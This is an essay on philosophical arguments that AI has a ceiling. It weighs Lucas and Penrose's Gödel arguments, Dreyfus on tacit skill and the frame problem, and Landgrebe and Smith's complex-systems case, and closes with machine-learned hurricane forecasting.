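The claim that AI has a ceiling compares machines with actual people, who make mistakes. If Penrose may dismiss people's mistakes as slips, an engineer may do the same for a program that later corrects its mistakes. Putnam pointed out that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can retract what they earlier counted as proved. Lucas had claimed in 1961 that the theorem would still apply to a fallible, self-correcting machine. Putnam appears to be right, because the statements that such a program settles on in the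 long run need not be the theorems of any formal system.

### Whether we could recognise our own algorithm

Another objection, made by Paul Benacerraf in 1967, is that the human mind may follow a consistent algorithm that we could not identify as our own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence of even a very complicated system. Even with their help, he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

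Koellner makes this objection precise with a formal theory called EAT, which describes arithmetic, truth, and what an idealised human mind could prove. In Lucas's favour, the theory assumes that this mind knows every truth of elementary logic (even those too long for anyone to read), proves only truths, and always knows when it has proved something.

William Reinhardt showed that, under these assumptions, the idealised mind cannot know that it is equal to any particular machine. He also showed that the assumptions are compatible with the mind being equal to some machine, so nobody can use them to prove that the mind is not a machine. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that the mind could even know that it was equal to some machine, as long as it did not know which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose mistook "I cannot know that I am this machine" for "I am not this machine", since the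 two claims are easy to confuse.

Penrose accepts that an unrecognisable algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, because it would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the usual axioms of set theory, an ability that gave our remote ancestors no benefit. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. But someone who believes the mind runs on algorithms can agree, as long as that capacity is computable. Penrose adds that if people built such an algorithm by letting a machine learn, they would know the learning procedure and could construct the corresponding formal system. However, people could have a system's complete code without knowing that the system is sound, and only knowing that it is sound would give them an advantage over it.

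### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either no machine can match the idealised human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical questions that this mind could never settle, or both.

Suppose some machine produces exactly the statements that the idealised mind can prove, and that all of them are true. The machine is then consistent, so it has a true Gödel sentence that it does not produce. The mind cannot prove this sentence either, because it proves only what the machine produces. It also cannot prove the negation, which is false, so it could never settle the sentence.

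Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Reinhardt later derived it formally in EAT. Gödel believed that the first half was true and that no question was beyond human reason, but he didn't think he could prove it.

Neither half of Gödel's disjunction implies that AI must remain below the human level. If the second half is true and the first is false, some machine equals even the idealised mind. If the first half is true, machines fall short of a mathematician who never dies and corrects every mistake, but that doesn't settle how machines compare with real mathematicians. D. Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a person produces only a finite amount in a lifetime, and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person could still do. But nobody has shown that what a real person could do in the rest of her life is beyond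 every machine.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a new argument that seems to avoid the question of whether we could recognise our own algorithm. It starts from a mere supposition about which system one is:

1. Suppose that the formal system F captures every method of proof open to me, or "I am F" for short.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. On the supposition, that statement is true, so F′ is sound as well.
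4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have just proved that *if I am F*, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. Since F captures all my methods, F can prove this too.
6. F′ contains "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found this argument much more interesting than Penrose's first one and noted that most readers had overlooked it. He located the flaw in step 2, because the assumption that we know our own methods to be sound leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines.

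Stern's reconstruction shows that two principles the argument needs contradict each other. The first is that whatever I can prove is true. The second is that once I have proved something, I can also prove that I can prove it. The contradiction comes from a sentence D that means "I cannot prove D". If I could prove D, it would be true by the first principle, and so I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove D. But that is what D means, so I have just proved D, and by the second principle I can prove that I can prove it. By the first principle, I can therefore prove D, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that I cannot. Since the two principles produce a contradiction without the supposition that I am F, the contradiction in step 6 is no evidence against that supposition.

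Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if one considers only statements that a particular computation never halts. He imagined an oracle that states only truths of this kind and can believe, without contradiction, that it never errs. Even if this is true of the oracle, the argument still fails, because the statement in step 5 begins "if I am F" and so is about the speaker and the speaker's methods, not only about a computation. Stern finds that restricting the principles to arithmetic invalidates two of the steps, including the one that leads to this statement.

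Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined Penrose's argument in a formal theory called DTK, which allows statements about truth and provability to refer to themselves, and proved that the argument is invalid there. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but neither half can be proved or refuted, even with stronger assumptions about what the idealised mind can prove. Koellner also gave reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would rescue the argument. Stern found theories of truth that yield a different argument that the mind is not a machine, but it depends on how they treat the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true"), and he regards it as a technical oddity.

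### Quantum physics in the brain

Penrose reasons that if mathematical understanding is not computable and the brain is a physical object, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. He does not conclude that the mind is immaterial. The known laws of physics do not seem to provide an uncomputable process, so he looks for one in a theory of how quantum states collapse, which does not yet exist. An ordinary quantum computer would not be enough, because it can compute only what a Turing machine can, though sometimes much faster.

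With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose located the process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, including neurons. Several critics cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that this could work. Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to matter much, and that Penrose himself accepts that neurons fire in a classical way. Tim Maudlin questioned whether the argument from Gödel has any bearing on physics at all. Penrose and Hameroff have defended the model, calling the arguments of two other critics, Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, misleading and partly incorrect. The dispute was still going on in 2014, when the journal *Physics of Life Reviews* published *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"*.

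If the argument from Gödel fails, there is little reason to expect uncomputable physics in the brain. Even if the brain did use such physics, engineers might be able to build it into a machine, as Deutsch's point about uncomputable processes suggests.

### A system that never errs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's and Turing's reasoning to AI. They consider a system that judges whether programs always halt, and that may answer "don't know". The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *trusted* if some group of people assumes it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

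In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof then uses this program:

1. Run A on the text of this program.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. If A answers anything else, halt.

If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program reaches line 3 and halts. People who trust A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved, but A cannot answer correctly. A longer version of the program covers systems that use chance or may run forever.

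The difficulty also arises with time limits. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program for any number of steps T. People who trust A have a short proof that the program does not halt within T steps, but A needs almost T steps to reach that answer.

A second machine, B, could do what the people do. Their proof takes a few lines of elementary logic and assumes that A is accurate. With the same assumption built in, B could derive the same conclusion and answer "well-behaved", which would be correct if A really is accurate. A could not give the same answer, because the program would then loop forever and make the answer wrong. There would be another program that B could not judge, but that is not evidence of a difference between humans and machines.

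People can be in A's position too. Imagine a device that asks Anna whether it will stop. If she answers yes within a minute, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. If Anna never gives a wrong answer, she won't say yes, so the device will stop. Anyone else who trusts her can correctly say during that minute that it will stop, but she can't. C. H. Whiteley made much the same point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which others can assert without difficulty.

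Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a system lacks human-level reasoning if it fails to solve even one problem that some human can solve. No person meets this standard, since everyone fails at some problems that others have solved. A system could achieve AGI while failing on programs built specially to defeat it.

The people's proof also depends on their trust that A is accurate. If it isn't, A might answer "well-behaved", and the program would then run forever. They have proved only that the program halts *if A is accurate*, and A could prove this too. Lucas's argument had the same gap, since it relied on the machine being consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing for the general superiority of human reasoning, and they describe their result as a worst case. Their theorem also allows for a system that reasons at the human level and is occasionally wrong, as human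 mathematicians are.

### Proofs found by AI

Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, writes that AI systems now prove and check results better than the best human mathematicians. They can already produce new proofs, and the rate may soon exceed anything mathematicians have experienced.

Computer-checked proofs do not refute Lucas's argument. Each is a derivation in some formal system, and he never denied that machines could find such derivations. His claim was about each machine's own Gödel sentence, which a machine could fail to prove even if it solved every famous open problem in mathematics.

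They do count against using his argument, or Penrose's, to set a practical limit on AI. Penrose says that mathematicians work by grasping the abstract ideas behind a proof, and he believes that no computation can reproduce this understanding. Even if he is right, a machine does not need this understanding to outdo human mathematicians at finding proofs.

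## Skills and common sense that resist being written as rules

Another long-standing doubt about AI concerns skills far less rule-bound than mathematical proof, such as riding a bicycle, getting a joke or noticing that a friend is upset. People do these things well without being able to say how. Since a computer only follows instructions, a skill nobody can put into instructions seems beyond it.

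### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing (1950) called an early version of this the "argument from informality of behaviour". He agreed with its premise that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. Someone may have rules to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault might turn both lights on at once. Stopping is probably safest, but that decision may lead to a new difficulty that no rule covers.

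According to the argument, a person with a complete set of rules for living would be a machine, nobody has such a set, and so people are not machines. Turing pointed out that this doesn't follow, just as an animal that isn't a poodle may still be a dog, even though every poodle is a dog. He suspected that people miss the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as "stop at red", is something a person can know and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as Turing's example that a man will squeak if you pinch him.

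If the argument is about laws of behaviour, its logic is sound, because Turing accepted that every machine obeys such laws. But nobody knows that people lack them, and Turing thought scientists could never claim to have searched enough to rule them out. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. Although the program followed exact rules, he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

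### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. Smith (2024) draws on his account in *LLMs and practical knowledge* to argue against AGI. In one of Polanyi's examples, trainee radiologists attend a lecture on X-ray images. What they see depends on what the expert tells them, but they can't fully understand the expert until they start to see the right structures. Scientists likewise learn by experience whose results to trust and which odd readings matter. Smith infers that the rules of the higher human activities "are not and cannot be fully known to the performer", and that AI will therefore fail at science.

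However, someone else may know the rule that a skilled person follows unknowingly. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers slightly left, which brings the wheels back under her. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but an engineer can write the rule in one line.

Polanyi thought a pupil had to learn by doing, in contact with a master, when nobody could find the rule. That is a good reason to expect little from a rulebook for reading X-rays, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could learn from many thousands of X-rays labelled by experts, since the experts would not have to explain their labels.

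### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned these doubts into a sustained case against AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he reviewed the programs of the day for the RAND Corporation and found early successes followed by stagnation. One celebrated chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He thought the failures had a common cause, which he illustrated with betting on horses.

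A gambler usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past results, and a computer given these facts might do better than an average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them all would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

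1. A digital computer can use only information that is discrete and unambiguous.
2. In everyday life, indefinitely many facts might matter to a decision, and which of them do matter depends on the situation.
3. Nobody can list all these facts in advance, or state rules that pick out the relevant ones in every situation.
4. People manage without such a list or such rules, because possibly relevant facts stay at the fringes of their awareness.
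5. So no program for a digital computer can match people in everyday life.

Dreyfus supported step 3 with two further difficulties. A program that picks out the facts essential to a problem needs a way to tell which facts are essential, and if another program supplies it, that program has the same need. Interpreting language could also become circular, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings the program has yet to settle.

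Even if all of this is right, steps 1 to 4 show only that nobody can write the program by stating the rules, while step 5 says that no such program exists. To reach step 5, Dreyfus needs the hidden premise that a program can contain only rules that somebody was able to state. The computer scientist Seymour Papert objected to this reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists.

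Dreyfus claimed less than his reputation suggests, because he set a limit only on digital computers and left room for some other kind of machine to equal people. He wrote that a lasting limit on machines would have to be one "from which human information processing is free". He accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry and that a digital computer could therefore simulate it in principle, but thought this impossible in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He expected progress in the hardest areas to require an entirely different sort of computer, with the brain as the only existing prototype.

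### The frame problem

Dreyfus's worry about relevance is closely related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a household robot stores facts as a list of sentences: the cup is on the table, the cup is blue, the spoon is in the cup, the kettle is off, the window is open. It also has a rule that any object it moves to a place is then at that place. The robot moves the cup to the sink.

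The robot can derive from its rule that the cup is now in the sink. It can't derive that the cup is still blue or that the kettle is still off, because the rule covers only the moved object's location. A programmer could add a sentence for each fact that an action leaves unchanged, such as "moving an object does not change its colour." But with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, she might need nearly 100,000 of these sentences.

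Logicians later found more compact methods. One is to have the robot assume that everything stays the same unless a rule specifies a change. This works for the kettle, but the robot now wrongly assumes that the spoon is still on the table. The programmer can add a rule that the contents of a container move with it. But the cup was also holding down a letter, which now blows out of the window. She could add a rule for that too, but there will be other effects that her rules don't cover.

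*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) treats the frame problem as a version of this wider problem of relevance. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had proposed storing facts in "frames" for typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, so that a program would consult only the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. If it needed a second frame for that, it would need a third to select the second, and so on.

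Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of relying on a stored description that could go out of date. Such a robot would look to see where the letter had gone. Dreyfus thought this an important advance but said it avoided the frame problem without solving it. The robots, he said, responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings and could not cope when something new became relevant.

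Jerry Fodor used the frame problem to argue that thinking can't all be computation of the familiar kind, which works step by step on small pieces of information. But whether a fact matters can depend on everything else one believes. For example, an open window matters when someone moves a cup only because the cup was holding down a letter. In the worst case, a program would have to consider every combination of facts, which is intractable.

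But people sometimes lose letters this way, so they don't always solve the problem exactly. A robot could match them with a method that usually identifies what matters, and the difficulty of an exact solution is little evidence of how hard such a method is to find.

### Skills that nobody writes down

Machine learning removed the need to state the rules. For the early programs that Dreyfus criticised, people worked out how to do a task and wrote the method into the program. An engineer who trains a neural network writes only a general learning procedure. To build a network that recognises handwritten digits, she supplies thousands of images with the right answers, without having to say what makes a 3 look different from an 8. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors.

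The result is still an algorithm. Recognising a digit takes a long series of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition, which a person could do on paper. The information is also discrete and unambiguous, as step 1 requires, because each image is a grid of numbers. But nobody has made explicit which patterns in the grid matter. The hidden premise is therefore false, because a program can contain a method that nobody was able to state.

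Turing suggested building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, and he predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes an early case, in which Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on family relationships. A few of its internal units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation or nationality, but most matched nothing anyone had a name for.

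Whether a neural network's skill counts as formalised depends on what "formalised" means. The network's weights and operations specify exactly what it does, in equations, but they don't provide a theory of the subject in terms a person would recognise.

### Refuted or vindicated

These developments can be read as refuting Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviews the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation: games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He finds that systems based on neural networks outperform humans in all of them except problem solving. That exception looks dated now that AI systems have proved famous open conjectures. Dreyfus's 1965 paper also included a table of intellectual activities and the kinds of program suited to them. The table listed "None" for riddles, translation between natural languages, and the recognition of varied or distorted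 patterns.

Landgrebe and Smith take the opposite view in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say Dreyfus was right from the beginning that AI based on logic would fail and that logically formulated thoughts are the end product of only a tiny part of mental activity. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had already suggested in 1988 that common sense may be a skill and not a theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how they typically behave without acquiring any laws of physics. If neural networks succeeded, this would support philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had held that people act intelligently in the everyday world without a theory of it.

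Dreyfus was right that researchers would not get common sense into a computer by writing down facts and rules, although leading figures in the field expected to at the time. He was wrong that digital computers could therefore make little progress with language and perception, because the networks that now translate and recognise images run on digital computers. Only the second claim would limit what AI can do. Bales and colleagues say, more cautiously, that machine learning has moved beyond many of the approaches Dreyfus criticised.

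### Whether intelligence needs a body

Dreyfus also argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the body is indispensable to intelligence, a claim that doesn't depend on how programmers work. He objected that AI researchers had followed a tradition from Plato to Descartes in which the body gets in the way of reason. The 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, kept chapters on the body, the situations people find themselves in, and human needs.

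Dreyfus and Dreyfus applied this to neural networks. A network has to generalise, which means treating new cases like old cases of the same type, but there can be more than one way to decide what counts as the same type. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which answers are reasonable. A designer can build her own sense of this into a network (an inductive bias), but Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the network would then lack the common sense to adapt to other contexts. They suggested that a network might need a brain like ours, a humanlike body, and our needs, desires and emotions to generalise as people do.

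This conjecture was reasonable when networks were small and each learned one narrow task. Since then, large language models, which have no bodies, have learned from text much of what people find reasonable. People with bodies wrote that text, so the models may be relying on human experience, but the conjecture was about what a network itself would need.

Turing had played down the need for legs and eyes, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and still received an education. Her example supports his point less than he suggests, because she could touch things and her teacher spelled words into her hand. But even if intelligence needs a body, engineers can build robots. The argument would then rule out AI that exists only as software on a server and leave open how capable a robot could become.

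### Skills below awareness

Landgrebe and Smith argue a newer version of the view directly against machine learning. They hold that practical intelligence works unconsciously, dominates human behaviour and underlies intellectual ability. They say machines can't acquire it because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available".

Smith illustrates practical knowledge with tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed in 2024, when he offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet about AGI. They included learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, babysitting in an unfamiliar home, and looking after an infirm person. Marcus predicted only that AI would not manage them by the end of 2025, but Smith believes AI will never succeed in many such areas.

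A skill can be unconscious and still leave data. Smith himself gives the example of the English *th*, which is voiced in "this" and voiceless in "thing". English speakers make this distinction without effort, and few know they are making it. Yet recordings of English speech contain it, and speech software trained on them pronounces both words correctly.

A robot can learn a physical skill without anyone writing down rules for it. In one common training method, an operator steers a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. A network then learns to predict the operator's next movement from the images. She doesn't have to explain how she folds a towel, and the recording includes small corrections that she may not notice making. The recording leaves out whatever the sensors miss, such as how firmly she would have gripped the cloth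 with her own fingers, but engineers can add sensors for touch and force.

Robots trained on such data have worked in places they had never been. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model, π0.5, whose training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. Robots running the model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they still made mistakes.

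Robots can also produce their own data by practising, which makes them less dependent on what people can record of human skill. In November 2025 the same company reported that a later model, π*0.6, had improved by practising tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, with some human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the rate of successful work and roughly halved the failures.

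These results show that useful data on practical skills exists. They don't show that robots will match people at everything on Marcus's list, since tidying a bedroom is much easier than keeping a toddler safe in one. Collecting the data is slow and expensive because someone has to operate the robots or let them practise, but this only delays progress and doesn't limit how skilled robots can become.

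Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the data is never *pertinent*, because it doesn't represent what the robot will meet later. Smith gives this reason for thinking that AI will fail at the tasks on the list. He says they involve complex systems, such as children and families, and that no sample of these systems' past behaviour represents their future behaviour. He says the same about conversation, even though people are fully aware of what they are talking about. His argument therefore depends entirely on what he and Landgrebe claim about complex systems, not on whether a skill is conscious.

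## The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have the most ambitious current argument for a ceiling on AI. They published it in 2022 in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, kept its core in a second edition in 2025, and defended it again in a paper in October 2026. In simplified form, Landgrebe and Smith reason as follows:

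1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

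They use "impossible" to mean that nobody will ever build an AGI, even with faster computers or new kinds of software, for mathematical reasons like those that rule out an algorithm for the halting problem. They think machines will never match even the general intelligence of a crow, though they expect great things from AI that does one narrow task, such as translation. They also rule out superintelligence, because they think only an AGI could design a machine more intelligent than itself.

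The model Landgrebe and Smith have in mind must be "adequate and synoptic". In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) explains that such a model gives predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. Much of the dispute is about how accurate those predictions must be.

### Seven marks of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A clock is a logic system, and the planets orbiting the sun come close to being one. A complex system has seven marks:

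- It evolves. Parts come and go, and its boundaries shift.
- Its parts are of different kinds, and how they interact depends on their kind. In a cell, some proteins switch others on, and a part can change its job over time.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, a property that the gamble below illustrates.
- It is driven, meaning that a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, as food does for an animal.
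- It depends on context. For example, the right length for a pause in a conversation differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party.
- It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

According to Landgrebe and Smith, any one of seven properties makes a system complex, and human intelligence has all of them. Simon is unsure about the last, because a healthy brain may operate close to chaos without becoming chaotic. But most of the properties clearly apply to brains, as they do to the weather, the economy and family life.

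*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) relates the example of the pause from their book. Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but rejects the book's title, because he thinks machines could still come to rule in a looser sense, through the effect on people of relying on them.

### A gamble that most players lose

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic for a given quantity if the average of that quantity over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who each roll it once.

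Landgrebe and Smith borrow their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In Peters, in *Ergodicity Economics*, the same kind of game serves as the best introduction to the topic that he knows. A player stakes all her wealth on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That works out at √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

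Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36, for an average of $110.25. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and the luckiest 0.2% hold over 90% of the money. The average across all players is therefore a very poor guide to any one player's prospects.

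*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) attacks the wider economic programme that Peters has built on such gambles. Landgrebe and Smith rely only on the arithmetic of the gambles, which is correct.

However, the gamble is easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and anyone who watches a few dozen rounds can work out the rule. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, shows that the gamble also has an ergodic quantity, the change in the logarithm of wealth. The average of this change over one player's long history equals the average over all players. So a process can be non-ergodic in one respect, ergodic in another, and fully predictable in its odds.

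Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. That may be so, but then the obstacle to modelling would be the lack of such patterns rather than non-ergodicity alone.

### From the gamble to training data

Landgrebe and Smith next apply the idea to machine learning. A system in training adjusts itself to reduce its average error on *n* examples,

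R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where *f*(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example *i*, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Engineers care about the error on cases the system has not met yet. The training error is a reliable guide to it only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, roughly meaning that the same kinds of cases turn up equally often.

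Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future situations never follow the distribution of the training data. They conclude that excellent results in training provide "no guarantee as to future performance". They make the same point about conversation in their book, describing a "constantly changing, evasive distribution" from which nobody can draw adequate samples because new behaviour can emerge at every stage (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, 2023).

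This weakness is real, since learned systems often do worse on cases unlike their training examples. But the argument works only if they always fail on such cases, and by enough to stay below the human level. The lack of a guarantee that they will do well doesn't show that.

Suppose a program learns to predict a player's next amount in the gamble from her current one, and every amount in its training data lies between $10 and $1,000. If her wealth then falls to three cents, that amount is outside the range the program was trained on, so the distribution has changed in just the way Landgrebe and Smith describe. A program that had memorised amounts would fail, but one that had learned the rule "multiply by 1.5 or 0.6" would do as well as before. How well the program does depends on whether the pattern it learned still holds, which depends on its inductive bias and on the world.

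Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the rules themselves change in families and conversations. Some rules do change. Slang dates quickly, and a trick that calms a child one month may enrage him the next. But toddlers still fall down stairs, and people still resent being ignored. A system can also take in new information after its initial training, by reading what someone has just said or by being retrained on recent data. How much this helps has to be tested by experiment, since no theorem about ergodicity settles it.

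### No known method and no possible method

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) focuses his criticism on the claim that nobody can model a complex system. He says this could mean either that no known mathematical method can model one or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first.

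Rapaport finds no proof in the book like Turing's about the halting problem. The book argues instead that modelling complex systems would take a discovery even more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's calculus, and that great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and asks whether physicists before Newton might have said the same about physics. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with perpetual motion is open to a similar objection, since a perpetual motion machine would violate well-established physical laws and nobody has identified a law that an AGI would violate.

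The definition of a complex system is also somewhat problematic. Rapaport notes that the book describes complex systems as ones that "cannot be modelled" in a way that gives reliable predictions for technology. If that is the definition, step 4 is true by definition, but the argument still needs proof that human intelligence belongs to a complex system in this sense. If the seven marks are the definition, the brain easily qualifies, but the argument still needs proof that nothing with those marks can be modelled well enough.

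Landgrebe and Smith have since answered that the limit comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They say human mathematics can describe only regularities, so it cannot describe driven, non-ergodic systems whose range of possible states changes. This is still not a proof, and the argument is too broad, since it would apply to any driven system. Rapaport points out that people built steam engines and computers, two of the book's own examples, without an exact account of how the basic forces combine inside them.

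Some evidence counts against Rapaport's view. The anonymous reviewer at Astral Codex Ten mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all their connections, but as of 2023 still could not model the worm's behaviour. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain soon. But the reviewer was not convinced that emulation is impossible, and found that the book bases very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions".

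### Whether a machine has to replicate a brain

According to step 2, the only route to AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system. Simon objects that "emulate" is ambiguous. Nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict its landfall to the minute and the square mile, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, an exact replica of Anna's brain might be out of reach even if engineers could build some other system with human-level intelligence. An exact replica would matter to Anna if she hoped to live on in a computer, but AGI doesn't require one.

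Rapaport also argues that human abilities cover a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not rely on perfect emulation. They argue that nobody understands how even a parrot handles an unfamiliar situation while foraging, so nobody knows how to emulate its intelligence, even approximately. But machine learning lets engineers give a machine a skill they don't understand themselves, which weakens this reply.

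Simon considers a fallback position for Landgrebe and Smith, that a machine would at least have to be a complex system itself. He sees no clear reason why it couldn't be. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. These simple rules produce patterns that move, collide and create further patterns.

Trained networks are another example. A network's weights change throughout training, and so can its training data. The process is non-ergodic, because it often gets stuck in one solution and never reaches the others, and it can be close to chaotic, because a slight difference at certain moments may lead to a different solution. After training, a language model shows a kind of context-dependence, because its "attention" mechanism makes the effect of each word depend on the words around it. If none of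 this counts, Simon adds, there are neural organoids, clusters of living nerve cells that scientists grow in the laboratory.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that any program is a complex system. They accept that a program's output may resemble a complex system's, but say that a computer, however complicated, remains a logic system with a fixed range of possible states. This may be right as a matter of definition, but AGI depends on what a machine can do, whether or not it has the seven marks of a complex system.

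### Hurricanes

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can at best partially emulate complex systems such as the human mind, just as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The weather is a good test of this claim because they use it to explain what they mean. Hurricanes are among the hardest parts of the weather to forecast.

Traditional models start from measurements of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model is a neural network that learned patterns from past weather, including thousands of storms, and contains none of these equations. It produces a forecast in minutes. It runs many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives forecasters an idea of how much to trust the result.

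The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in 2025. James Franklin, a former head of one of the center's branches, compared the season's forecasts and found that the model was the best at predicting where storms would go and how strong they would get in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Its track forecasts also beat the center's official ones, which human experts produce with the help of many models. Its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms in Jacobs's *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (2025).

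The forecasters had already begun to rely on DeepMind's model. When Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm with winds of 80 miles an hour, the center predicted, based largely on the model, that the storm would reach Category 5, the highest category. The center had never made such a forecast so early. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm.

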